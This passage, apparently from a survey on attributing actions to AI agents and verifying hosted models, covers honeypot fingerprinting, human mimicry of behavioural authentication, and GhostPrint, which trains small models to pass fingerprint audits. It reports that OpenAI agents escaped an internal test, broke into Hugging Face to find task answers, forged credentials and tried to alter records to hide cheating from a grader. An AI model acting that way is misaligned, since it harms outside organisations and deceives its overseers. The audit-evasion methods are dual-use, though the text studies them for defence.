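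The repaired rule also has a drawback, because a declared name can reveal a model that the defender has never seen, which the text classifier cannot do. In a small trial on the open internet, one of the traps recorded an attack and attributed it to DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. Neither the model nor the harness had been in the experiments. Under the repaired rule, the defender would ignore that name and assign the attack to whichever enrolled model wrote most similarly. However, the paper reports no independent confirmation that the attacker was telling the truth.

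The defender could instead compare the text with the template of the model the agent claims to be, and distrust the claim if another template is nearer. This would catch some impersonators but also raise many false alarms. On the A2A desk, the nearest template was the wrong one in 46% of ordinary runs. If one visitor in ten lied about its model, about four out of five distrusted claims would be true.

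In all of these runs, only the names were false. The study didn't test an agent that copies another model's writing style, or an attacker who has a second model rewrite the log entries before they reach the trap. Either might damage the text classifier far more than an instruction to hide a name, since the classifier relies entirely on small habits of wording and spelling. The 77% result shows that models don't change these habits when told to keep their identity secret, but they may still be able to.

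### Two real attacks

Investigators of real attacks have sometimes had much better evidence than behaviour. In July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek in Hermes Agent to find vulnerable servers and try to break into them. The team didn't have to infer either tool's name, because the agent had started a file server in the attacker's home directory, apparently by mistake, which exposed its session logs and configuration files, along with passwords for AI services and lists of targets.

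The attacker had tried to avoid being identified. He had switched off a header that attributes requests to Claude Code, set OpenAI's Codex to limit the storage of its responses, and sent the traffic of both tools through a third-party proxy. These measures partly worked. Unit 42 found that he had given Codex full access to his directories of attack code, but it recovered no Codex conversations and couldn't verify what, if anything, Codex had done there. It could be confident about DeepSeek because those session logs survived.

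The same records show how a defender could have drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct fingerprint. None of the recovered autonomous attacks succeeded. In a separate campaign, which he ran by hand with ordinary scripts, the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. A honeypot that recognised DeepSeek would have identified only the tool behind the failed attacks, because the successful ones used no agent.

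The second case is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that an autonomous agent system carried out the entire attack. The company had recognised that the attacker was an AI agent, but eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that it had not determined which model was responsible, or even whether a commercial provider hosted it.

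The agents belonged to OpenAI. They had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and were looking for the answers to its tasks. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity in the company's research systems on July 19. They did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face.

Matching records linked the attack to OpenAI. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after finding that the intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the storage account and the network name of a server inside OpenAI. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange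 as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

Behaviour therefore showed that an agent was at work and, separately, alerted OpenAI to a problem, but records showed whose agents they were. OpenAI doesn't describe comparing writing or working style in its attribution. An outsider could hardly have done so, because the model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nobody outside the company could have collected reference samples of its behaviour. OpenAI could attribute particular steps to that model or to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

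The agents shared their methods, which would have made such a comparison even harder. They left one another messages, tools and stolen credentials on an improvised message board. An agent running on the research model worked out how to execute commands on Hugging Face's servers, and an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol later used the same technique. An observer who relied on that technique to identify the model would have confused the two, even though neither was trying to impersonate the other.

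Records can mislead too. The storage account that linked the two investigations belonged to an uninvolved user whose credential had leaked online, so an investigator who only looked up its owner would have suspected the wrong person. The agents also forged administrator credentials that OpenAI's package server accepted as genuine. They sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their own work to hide cheating from an automated grader. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

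## People who imitate other people to pass behavioural authentication

Some phones and websites check who is using them by how the person moves, types or writes, which gives a thief a reason to imitate the owner. Researchers have tested this by telling people to copy another person's habits and counting how often the imitation succeeded. The main experiments date from 2006 to 2022. None of the studies of agents described so far ran the same test with one agent copying another.

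### Three kinds of impostor

A natural impostor uses the device without trying to copy its owner's behaviour. Researchers call this a zero-effort attack and can simulate it without recruiting attackers, by testing one participant's ordinary data against another's stored pattern. Many published false acceptance rates cover only this case. An imitator has watched the owner, in person or on video, and tries to behave the same way. A generator is a program that produces matching input, such as a sequence of pen or mouse positions, from samples of the owner's behaviour or from statistics about people in general.

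In the invented example, the furniture seller accepted 0.4% of strangers but 30% of mimics under the same rule. The studies of people provide real figures for that comparison.

### Comparing like with like

*Implicit Smartphone User Authentication with Sensors and Contextual Machine Learning* (Lee and Lee, 2017) describes SmarterYou, a system that keeps checking who is holding a phone after login. It uses the phone's accelerometer, which picks up broad movements such as walking, and its gyroscope, which picks up small rotations in how a person holds the phone. If the owner wears a smartwatch, it also uses the same two sensors in the watch. For every six seconds of data, it computes seven statistics per sensor on each device, or 28 for a phone and watch together.

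Before SmarterYou compares these numbers with the owner's, a separate classifier detects whether the user is stationary or moving. Lee and Lee trained it on other people's data, so it works without identifying the user, and it was right more than 99% of the time. SmarterYou then applies its model of how the owner behaves in that context.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure of shaking is about 1 when the owner sits and 5 when she walks, while a thief scores 2 and 4. A single range wide enough for everything the owner does runs from 1 to 5, so it accepts the thief in both contexts. Separate ranges of 0.5 to 1.5 for sitting and 4.5 to 5.5 for walking reject him in both. A score of 5 now matches the owner only if the user is walking. The likelihood ratio becomes

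P(behaviour given the same source and this context) ÷ P(behaviour given a different source and this context)

The furniture seller counted a familiar context as evidence that her visitor was the same buyer. SmarterYou uses the fact that someone is walking only to select the relevant part of the owner's past behaviour, not as evidence for or against that person being the owner.

Lee and Lee tested the system on 35 people who used the devices freely for one to two weeks.

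| Devices | Separate model for each context | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | No | 15.4% | 17.4% |
| Phone | Yes | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| Phone and watch | No | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| Phone and watch | Yes | 0.9% | 2.8% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter threshold could not have achieved.

These rates are for natural impostors. To test imitation, Lee and Lee filmed each victim, then asked other participants to study the video and copy the victim while doing the same tasks. They repeated this 20 times for each victim. After six seconds, 10% of the imitators still had access to the phone, and by 18 seconds none did. Lee and Lee don't report a false acceptance rate for imitators, but if 10% passed the first six-second check, success was roughly three and a half times as likely for imitators as it was for natural impostors.

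They also calculate that an attacker would pass three checks in a row with a probability of only 0.028³, or about 0.002%, but this uses the rate for natural impostors. A rate of 10% gives 0.1%. Both figures assume that the checks are independent, but someone who imitates well enough to pass once is probably better than average and so more likely to pass again.

### Copying a colleague in the office kitchen

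*BeeHIVE* (Krawiecka, Birnbach and colleagues, 2022) tested whether sensors could recognise people by how they handle everyday objects. Thirteen employees of a hotel company used eight objects in an office kitchen: four cupboards, a drawer, a mini oven, a microwave and a coffee machine. Sensors on each object recorded movement and noise levels. After everyone had completed 20 rounds, the researchers picked one participant at random as the victim. Six others watched the victim in person and imitated them the same day. The remaining six could study videos overnight before imitating the victim the next day. Both groups concentrated on the speed and force of the victim's movements, and one imitator counted the seconds spent on each object.

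For each type of attack, the researchers set the threshold so that 1% of attempts succeeded, then measured how often the system would reject the victim.

| Sensors used | Natural impostors | Imitators who watched video | Imitators who watched in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the object itself | 25% | 58% | 51% |
| On nearby objects only | 2.5% | 19% | 15% |
| Both | 2.5% | 25% | 29% |

With the nearby sensors, keeping imitators' success rate to the same 1% meant rejecting the victim six to eight times as often. BeeHIVE can tolerate this because a rejected user just has to approve the action on a phone. But an operator needs samples of imitation to set the threshold this way. If she set it using natural impostors, more than 1% of imitators would get through, and these figures don't show how many more.

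Requiring more behaviour helped. When the system combined its decisions on two objects by voting, it rejected the victim 8% of the time at the 1% threshold for video imitators.

The study had only one victim and six imitators per group, too few to establish whether video or watching in person is more useful to an attacker. Each person also used the kitchen in a separate session, so the system might have learned each session's background noise. Krawiecka and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because imitators did better than natural impostors and are unlikely to have tried to reproduce the noise.

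### When watching is enough

Imitators did much better against systems that recognise phone owners by how they swipe. Developers of these systems had argued that onlookers couldn't copy features they couldn't see, such as finger pressure. *Targeted Mimicry Attacks on Touch Input Based Implicit Authentication Schemes* (Khan, Hengartner and Vogel, 2016) tested three such systems with strict thresholds. Natural impostors passed between 0.2% and 4% of the time, depending on the system, and owners failed 20% of the time.

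Attackers who had watched short videos of their victims passed authentication in 84% of 128 attacker-victim pairs. Among the successful attackers, 90% had watched for two minutes or less, and 70% succeeded on the first attempt, which is about 59% of all pairs.

In another 128 pairings, the attackers practised with an app and 86% got through. The app displays one of the victim's typical swipes and gives one correction after each failed copy, such as starting further to the right. It corrects the features that are easiest to change first. The app needs the victim's touch data, but an attacker can get this by asking the victim to read an article on the attacker's phone.

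It isn't clear why imitation worked so much better here than against SmarterYou. A swipe may be easier to copy than the way someone carries a phone and moves their wrist, and the two studies also counted success differently. Khan and colleagues left out one system's features for walking users, since an attacker can choose to stand still. Matching by context has this weakness because an impostor can pick the context in which the owner is easiest to copy. A false acceptance rate averaged over contexts will then understate how often such an impostor is accepted.

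Typing is harder to imitate because the attacker has to reproduce many intervals to within milliseconds. Khan, Hengartner and Vogel (2018), in *Augmented Reality-based Mimicry Attacks on Behaviour-Based Smartphone Authentication*, found that attackers could obtain a victim's rhythm and learn it on a training screen, but often couldn't reproduce it accurately enough on the victim's phone, where only 6% of first attempts succeeded. The researchers then gave the attackers live guidance, in one version through a second phone that filmed the keyboard and displayed a moving target over the next key. With guidance, 73% of first attempts succeeded, and attackers eventually got through in 87% of attacks after an average of four minutes' practice.

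### Handwriting forged by a program

*Biometric Authentication Revisited* (Ballard, Monrose and Lopresti, 2006), an older study of handwriting, compares all three kinds of impostor most directly. It used 11,038 samples from 50 people, who wrote short phrases on tablet computers. Its authentication system stored an acceptable range for each of 36 features of a person's writing, such as its width and the total time taken. The system accepted a new sample if few enough features fell outside their ranges.

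They reported equal error rates. A system's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

| Source of the forgery | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Natural impostors | 5.5% |
| Imitators shown a picture of the writing | 6.0% |
| Imitators shown a replay of the pen's movement | 7.9% |
| Selected and trained imitators | 20.6% |
| A program | 27.4% |

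The trained imitators were nine people who had shown some talent for forgery. They learned which features such systems measure, then spent about two hours copying replays and comparing their attempts with the originals. Most of their targets were people whose writing was easy to forge, but adjusting for this reduced the rate only to 20.0%.

The program had no sample of the victim writing the phrase it had to forge. It cut samples of the victim's other writing into pieces of one to four characters and joined them to spell the phrase. It used statistics from other people with a similar style to set the spacing and pauses between pieces and to decide whether to connect them. Each forgery used pieces from about seven of the victim's samples on average.

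An operator who tested only natural impostors would have expected an error rate of 5.5%. If she had set her threshold on that basis, she would have accepted at least 27.4% of the program's forgeries, because the program's equal error rate is calculated at a stricter threshold than hers.

Untrained imitators gained little by comparison. At some thresholds they did worse than people who had a similar style but weren't trying to forge anything. Ballard and colleagues suggest that concentrating on the forgery made the imitators' writing unnatural.

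The study also offers a way to measure how hard a feature is to copy, which the furniture seller's learned weights left out. If r is the share of genuine samples that miss the stored range for a feature, and a is the share of forgeries that miss it, the feature's quality is

Q = (a − r + 1) ÷ 2

Total writing time scored 0.87, meaning forgers missed the range 74 percentage points more often than genuine writers. Writing width scored 0.65, a difference of only 30 points. The researchers chose their 36 features partly by this score, and the program still beat the system. The scores came from human forgers, who struggle to copy the timing of pen strokes, whereas a program can copy recorded timing exactly. Observers therefore have to measure a feature's resistance to forgery against the kind of forger they expect.

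Later attacks used generators to forge other behaviour, such as swiping and typing. As Khan and colleagues report, Serwadda and Phoha built a robot that swiped in a generic human way and raised the equal error rate of a swiping system from 5% to 50%. Their program for forging keyboard typing, based on statistics from more than 3,000 people, raised another system's rate from 28% to 84%. A rate above 50% means the system accepted the forgeries more often than the owner's own typing. Neither attack required a close copy of the victim's behaviour.

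*Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics* (2019) considers an attacker who has recordings of a user's mouse movements but no access to the system that checks them. Programs that imitated the recordings could evade the system. They often did better than programs designed to fool a substitute for it, unless the attacker guessed how the real one was built.

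### When the imitator is an agent

The clearest lesson for agents is that a system that rarely accepts natural impostors can still often accept imitators. The unenrolled models that LIDAR wrongly accepted were working in their own way. The studies of people suggest there would be more errors if a model copied the one it claimed to be, but we can't tell from them how many more.

Matching by context also applies to AI agents, and LIDAR already does it by storing separate references for each harness. But an agent's operator can choose the harness and often the task, just as a phone thief can choose to stand still.

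The difficulties that held human imitators back mostly don't apply to AI agents. A person has to remember what to copy while controlling their hands. An agent can keep samples of its target's writing in context and consult them at every step, and its developer can train it to reproduce the target's style. Its harness can replay recorded intervals between key presses exactly, although the harness can't make a slow model decide faster.

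An agent's choices may be harder to forge than its timing. The people in these experiments copied short, familiar actions, and the handwriting program was given the phrase in advance. An impostor posing as a buying agent has to respond to offers that the real agent may never have received. Recordings of the real agent aren't enough for this unless the impostor can also predict how it would respond.

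A stranger's agent that uses the same model and harness as the buyer's agent is a natural impostor. This has no close human equivalent, because a phone thief doesn't have the owner's body. The nearest comparison is the writers with styles similar to their targets' who outdid some deliberate forgers, but their bodies still differed from their targets'.

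## Training one model to pass as another

The dishonest providers in the LIDAR and AgentTrace experiments gave a substitute model new instructions but never retrained it. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) instead trained small models to answer like larger ones and measured how often published fingerprint tests accepted the copies as the larger models. They call their method GhostPrint.

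### What the provider knows about the test

Zhang and colleagues describe an audit in terms of a distribution of queries, a budget of n queries and a decision rule g. The customer draws n queries from the distribution and applies g to the answers. The rule returns 1 to accept the answers as the advertised model's and 0 to reject them.

The provider knows the distribution and the rule, so it can draw practice queries and build its own version of the test, but it doesn't know which n queries the customer will draw. It can change the small model's weights and collect answers from the large one. To make money, it needs a copy that passes, still serves ordinary customers acceptably, and costs little to train.

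The argument for assuming that the test is public comes from Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. An audit is credible only if other people can check it, which requires the auditor to disclose her method and queries. This is a good reason to publish eventually, but she could keep the kind of question secret until she has finished, then use a different kind next time.

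### Matching the larger model only where the auditor looks

GhostPrint uses a low-rank update, a common way to adapt a model with little compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to them. For a single weight matrix, let W belong to the large model and W′ to the small one, and let R = W − W′. The correction is a product of two thin matrices, AB, with rank at most r, meaning that it acts in at most r independent directions, where r is small. After the update, the remaining error on an input x is (R − AB)x.

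No such correction can reproduce W on every input if W has rank k₁, W′ has a lower rank k₂, and r is less than k₁ − k₂. Whatever the correction, some input of length 1 gives

‖(R − AB)x‖ ≥ σ

where σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of R. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along its independent directions. If the ranks are 100 and 60, R acts in at least 40 directions, and a correction of rank 10 leaves at least 30 of them. But σ may be tiny, so the guaranteed error may be too small for anyone to notice.

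The provider can do much better if it only has to match the large model on the audit's queries. Represent each query as a vector, centred so that the average is zero. The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the queries' covariance matrix measure how much the queries vary along each direction. With the best correction,

average of ‖(R − AB)x‖² ≤ ‖R‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …)

where ‖R‖ is the largest singular value of R. The correction can cancel R along the r directions in which the queries vary most, so only the other directions contribute.

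In an invented example, ‖R‖ is 1, r is 3, and the eigenvalues are 50, 30, 15, 3, 1 and 1. The average squared error is then at most 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, compared with a limit of 100 without correction. If the queries vary more evenly, with eigenvalues 20, 20, 15, 15, 15 and 15, the limit after correction is 45. Because these are only upper limits, they show that narrow audits are vulnerable but not that broad ones are safe. Zhang and colleagues present the result as being about limited query budgets, but the limit doesn't depend on n. Asking more questions of the same kind makes any remaining difference easier to detect but doesn't change the limit.

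The provider also needs to match only what the auditor's classifier can detect. If C is a weight matrix in that classifier, the largest error that C can pick up on an input of length 1, after the best correction, is exactly

σᵣ₊₁(CᵀR)

which is the (r + 1)th largest singular value of CᵀR. When C has rank r or less, this is zero. A classifier that responded to only two properties of an output could therefore accept a copy that differed in every other respect. The classifier's learned weights show the provider which differences it has to remove.

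These results don't carry over directly to whole models. A language model has many matrices with non-linear steps between them, and an error in one layer changes the input to the next. A small model often has fewer layers, so some of the large model's matrices have no counterpart. The impossibility result doesn't carry over either, because models with different weights can produce the same text. The condition for zero error is also hard to meet, because a neural-network classifier usually has hundreds of dimensions and takes finished text as input rather than the output of one matrix. The theory makes successful imitation plausible, but we need experiments to measure how often it works.

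### Two tests that use ordinary prompts

The paper's conclusion mentions four auditors, but its experiments cover three. One of these, LLMmap, relies on unusual questions, many of them about the model's identity. The other two can use ordinary prompts.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a provider's answers with answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model. They score two answers by the number of positions at which they have the same character or token, then calculate

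distance = average similarity within the provider's answers + average similarity within the trusted answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If the averages are 12, 12 and 9, the distance is 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. At the usual threshold, she rejects the provider's claim if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large.

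Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with 10 answers to each, and detected every substitution of one model for another except within the Llama family, where they detected about 75%. They also tested 31 commercial services running Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe the idiosyncrasy classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They trained a text-embedding model on about 10,000 answers from each candidate to identify which one had written a given answer. It was right 97.1% of the time among five chat models, and 59.8% of the time among four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy for the five chat models was still 88.9% when the researchers shuffled the words in each answer, so much of the evidence was in word choice.

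Their work also gave an early sign that training could defeat such a classifier. When they trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT-generated dialogues, the classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

### How often the copies passed

Zhang and colleagues used three model families: Gemma-1.1 (2 and 7 billion parameters), Qwen2 (1.5 and 7 billion) and Phi-3 (3.8 and 14 billion). The table shows how often each test accepted a model as the larger member of its family.

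| Family | Test | Small model before training | Trained copy | Genuine large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 | LLMmap | 12% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemma-1.1 | Idiosyncrasy classifier | 7% | 59% | 99% |
| Gemma-1.1 | Model Equality Testing | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | LLMmap | 4% | 76% | 81% |
| Qwen2 | Idiosyncrasy classifier | 7% | 71% | 99% |
| Qwen2 | Model Equality Testing | 33% | 40% | 97% |
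| Phi-3 | LLMmap | 6% | 80% | 91% |
| Phi-3 | Idiosyncrasy classifier | 29% | 64% | 77% |
| Phi-3 | Model Equality Testing | 43% | 60% | 97% |

The copies passed LLMmap nearly as often as the genuine models, and the Gemma copy passed more often than the genuine one. The gains on Model Equality Testing are much less certain, because each figure comes from only 30 runs. For Qwen2, the increase from 33% to 40% is two more passes.

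The figures for trained copies also somewhat overstate how well a single copy does across the tests, because Zhang and colleagues trained six copies per family and reported the best result on each test. The Gemma copy that passed LLMmap 95% of the time passed the idiosyncrasy classifier only 31% of the time.

The experiments didn't include frontier-scale models, for lack of computing power, and even the large models tested date from 2024. The experiments also covered written answers rather than agents at work, so a copy that passes might still fail LIDAR, which records how an agent goes about a programming task.

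Some simpler methods also worked. One was to recognise LLMmap's questions and send them to the genuine model, which the LIDAR and AgentTrace papers did not test. This passed LLMmap 35% of the time for Gemma and 70% for the other two families, but had no effect on the idiosyncrasy classifier, which uses ordinary prompts. Giving the small Phi-3 model five sample answers from the large one raised its pass rate on that classifier to 71%, higher than training did.

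### Keeping the questions secret

New queries of a known kind would not have stopped GhostPrint, because the researchers tested the copies on queries held back from training. Keeping the kind of query secret might have stopped it, since copies trained on ordinary chat prompts passed LLMmap at most 35% of the time, while those trained on LLMmap's own kind of question passed at least 74% of the time.

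Keeping the classifier secret mattered less. In a separate comparison, training partly on answers that scored well on the provider's own version of the test raised the copies' pass rate on the idiosyncrasy classifier by only 4 to 7 percentage points. Most of the copies' success came from imitating the large model's answers.

A provider may still be able to recognise secret questions. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) examines tests that detect tampering with a model behind an API by using inputs whose responses change when the model is slightly altered. It proves that the more sensitive these inputs are compared with ordinary ones, the easier the two must be to tell apart statistically. A provider who knew the method but not the exact inputs could detect them almost perfectly and answer them with the original model.

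Everyday questions would be harder to recognise. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) repeatedly asks a model for things like a random number, colour or city, in four languages, and compares the distribution of its one-word answers with a reference. The equal error rate was 10.6% with about 120 queries and 7.3% with the full set of questions. Collecting the data cost about 21 cents per model. The method excludes models whose reasoning mode users can't switch off.

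Bruckner argues that a provider can't cheaply fake these answers, because matching a model's distributions on arbitrary prompts amounts to running that model. He doesn't test this against a model trained to imitate another. An audit would use a limited family of short questions, and the theory behind GhostPrint suggests that narrow families of questions are the easiest to match.

### More answers and better classifiers

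GhostPrint evaluated Model Equality Testing with unusually small audits of one prompt and ten answers each. Zhang and colleagues chose this size to make the comparison with the other tests fairer, since those judge a single answer. But these audits were weak to begin with, since Phi-3 passed 43% of them before it was trained to imitate another model.

With ten answers per prompt, the best Phi-3 copy trained for a single test passed less than half the time once the audit reached 20 prompts, about the size that Gao and colleagues used. A combined copy, trained for all three tests, passed more than half the time with up to 30 prompts. The paper reports that 50 prompts with 20 answers each exposed every copy, but it also gives an average p-value of 0.086 for the combined Phi-3 copy, above the 0.05 threshold for rejection.

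Zhang and colleagues consider 1,000 answers per audit impractical for frequent use. But at the highest price Gao and colleagues paid, 1,000 answers of similar length would cost at most about $5. That seems affordable for a company with a large bill, though the most expensive current models could cost more.

An auditor could also run the idiosyncrasy classifier on many answers and combine the verdicts. Suppose she requires at least 17 of 20 answers to pass. If the classifier's errors on different answers are independent, she would almost never reject the genuine Gemma model and would accept the copy about 1% of the time. For Phi-3, where the genuine model passes 77% of the time and the copy 64%, she would need about 125 answers to keep both kinds of error near 5%. The researchers did not test combining verdicts. It would not help with LLMmap and Gemma, because the copy passes each question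 more often than the genuine model.

Larger audits also struggle to catch a provider that cheats only occasionally. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a large model with answers from a quantised version, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised version, Model Equality Testing detected the substitution only about as often as it raised false alarms. A provider doing this would save money on only a fifth of its traffic, and the experiment didn't involve a trained copy.

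A stronger classifier might detect differences between the copy and the original that training did not remove. Sun and colleagues raised accuracy on the five chat models from about 91% to 97.1% by using a newer embedding model. Nobody has measured how much the newer embedding model would help against GhostPrint, and a provider that knew about the new classifier could train against it too.

How easily a copy fools a classifier may depend as much on how the classifier learned to separate two models as on its strength. When Zhang and colleagues trained small Gemma and Qwen2 models to imitate the other family's large model, the copies passed the idiosyncrasy classifier 95% and 97% of the time, more often than any copy within a family. This may be because a classifier trained on two different families relies on obvious differences in style, which are easy to copy. The same copies passed LLMmap,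 which chooses among 52 models, 0% and 6% of the time.

### When the auditor changes the test

An auditor can replace a test that providers have learned to pass. To see whether a provider could adapt, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate update for each test and added a component that controls how much each update contributes. Depending on the model family, the resulting model passed LLMmap 77% to 86% of the time, the idiosyncrasy classifier 51% to 58%, and the one-prompt version of Model Equality Testing 17% to 53%.

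When they left out the update for LLMmap, the pass rate on LLMmap fell to 20% for Gemma and Qwen2 and to zero for Phi-3. A new kind of test can therefore work well until the provider trains for it. The auditor has to design and calibrate each new test, while the provider needs another small training run. The paper describes such training as inexpensive but gives no figure in money or computing time, so it is hard to say which side could keep this up longer.

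### Checking ability instead of style

The copies sounded more like the large models without becoming much more capable. On three standard benchmarks, they scored at most 2.4 percentage points below and at most 1.5 points above the small models they started from. The Gemma copy solved 8.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while the large Gemma model solved 49.6%.

A customer could use this gap to detect the copy. If she asked 15 new problems of the same difficulty and required at least four correct answers, the genuine Gemma model would pass about 98% of the time and the copy about 4%. For Phi-3, whose copy scored 78.0% against 85.5% for the large model, she would need nearly 300 problems to keep both error rates near 5%. She would have to write the problems herself, because a provider could send published ones to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider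 can also blame a low score on an undisclosed temperature setting.

### Evidence from inside the provider's system

Some proposals require more than text from the provider. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) identifies a model by an ellipse that its output probabilities fit. Forging this signature is hard, but easier than breaking a cryptographic code. Few providers disclose the probabilities that an auditor needs to check it.

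*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) has the provider attach a cryptographic commitment to every answer. The commitment fixes a record of the model's internal features that an auditor can later inspect. The paper's threat model includes an attacker who trains a limited update to pass the test, but not one who retrains the whole model.

Auditors could also check the computation itself. Full cryptographic proofs have been far too slow for large models. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) aims to audit language models with little extra computation, but assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of queries.

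Hardware attestation would distinguish a copy from the original no matter how closely their answers matched. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can produce signed evidence of the software and weights it has loaded. A copy has different weights, so its evidence would differ from the original's.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about 3% and the wait for the first token rose by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, throughput fell by 15%. They did not measure resistance to attack.

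The larger obstacle is that the provider has to cooperate by using suitable hardware and serving software that outsiders can inspect. Customers also need a trustworthy record of the correct weights, and they have to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the provider.

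## Telling a continuing agent from a copy of its persona

Hardware attestation would not help the furniture seller if an impersonator ran the same model as her buyer, in the same harness and with the same persona. A persona is the name, character and manner that an operator instructs an agent to present, and an impersonator who has the buyer's system prompt can reproduce it exactly. The copy would still lack the buyer's lineage, the history of interactions and memory that distinguishes one running agent from others with the same design.

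### Questions that a profile can't answer

*The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) describes two agents called Mara with the same public profile. Both are 30-year-old software engineers from Montana with the same education, hobbies and personality. One built robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia, while the other worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. If someone asks where Mara found the best matcha in Kyoto, a model that has only the profile can invent a tea shop, because it knows about Kyoto from its training. The answer would sound like Mara but would be false for the one who lived in Seattle. He and Yu therefore test whether an agent knows its own history and whether it avoids claiming experiences it never had.

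A question can separate two lineages only if its answer depends on something the profile leaves out. Let H₁, …, Hₘ be histories that share one profile, and let A(H, q) be the set of answers to question q that are valid for history H. The question separates the histories if no answer is valid for two of them:

A(Hᵢ, q) ∩ A(Hⱼ, q) = ∅ whenever i ≠ j

He and Yu prove that an agent with only the profile then gives a valid answer with probability at most 1/m, averaged over the m histories. The agent receives the same profile and question whichever history it is supposed to have, so the probability that it gives any particular answer is the same for every history. Each answer is valid for at most one history, so the m probabilities of a valid answer add up to at most 1.

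The seller could use such a question on Friday. On Monday she had ended the haggling with the real buyer by waiving the delivery charge, and the copy took no part in that exchange. She asks, "What did I give up at the end on Monday?" The buyer's valid answer is the delivery charge, while the copy's is that it has never dealt with her.

Suppose an agent with only the profile names the delivery charge 30% of the time, says they have never dealt 50% of the time, and names some other concession 20% of the time. Its answer is valid 30% of the time for the buyer's history and 50% of the time for the copy's. The average is 40%, below the limit of 50%. Asking whether the agent likes fast delivery would be useless, because the buyer and the copy would both say yes.

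The limit applies to the average, but an impersonator only has to answer as the buyer would, so it would never admit to being a stranger. However, it doesn't know which concession the seller made. If she was equally likely to have made any of 20 concessions, the copy will guess right 5% of the time. If she waives the delivery charge in 40% of her deals, a copy that knows her habits can pass 40% of the time by guessing that she did so. She should therefore ask about details that are hard to predict.

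### A pilot with four invented lives

He and Yu plan to ask 10,000 questions about 50 invented lives. So far they have run a pilot with two pairs of lives and 22 questions, ten of which meet the condition above. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 with different amounts of each life's history.

With only the profile, neither model ever gave the answer that matched the right history. Random guessing could have done better, but the models rarely guessed, and nearly all their answers matched neither history. An impersonator would tell its agent to guess, so a copy would probably pass more than 0% of the time.

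With the history, both models gave the answer that matched the right life between 87.5% and 100% of the time, depending on whether they received the full record, a few retrieved entries or an organised summary. These scores mostly show that a model can use facts it has just received. A copy with the same records would presumably do as well. He and Yu state that their limit no longer applies once an agent receives anything that distinguishes its history from the others.

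Agents with the right history also made mistakes. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol had exactly the relevant records, it gave in to pressure and confirmed that it had attended a 2018 genetics symposium in Chicago that never took place. If the seller sets a trap by thanking her visitor for a favour it never did, the real buyer might accept the thanks, just as a copy might.

The scoring is also preliminary. One program extracts the claims in each answer without information about which history is correct, and another compares them with a hidden list of required and forbidden claims. When He and Yu corrected faults in these programs, 69 of 384 verdicts changed. They have not yet done their planned check against human readers.

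### A persona that disappeared when the session resumed

The genuine agent can also stop behaving like itself. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a personal assistant called Paul that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on the chat service Discord. Its harness also sent it regular automated messages, called heartbeats, that prompted it to check for work. In February 2026, the user greeted Paul, and the agent replied that it could not send messages on Discord and referred to Paul as someone else.

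Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had worn the persona away. He tested this by keeping the persona in the system prompt throughout 46 trials, including an exact replay of the incident, and found no failures. The cause was in the software that connected the agent to Discord, which supplied the persona when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In a two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, while all 21 earlier messages remained. Someone reading the conversation wouldn't have noticed the loss, because the system prompt isn't part of it.

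He then ran the same model in the Claude Code harness and sent between one and 15 heartbeats before a human greeting.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Persona supplied on every turn | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| Persona supplied only on the first turn | 37 of 40 failed |
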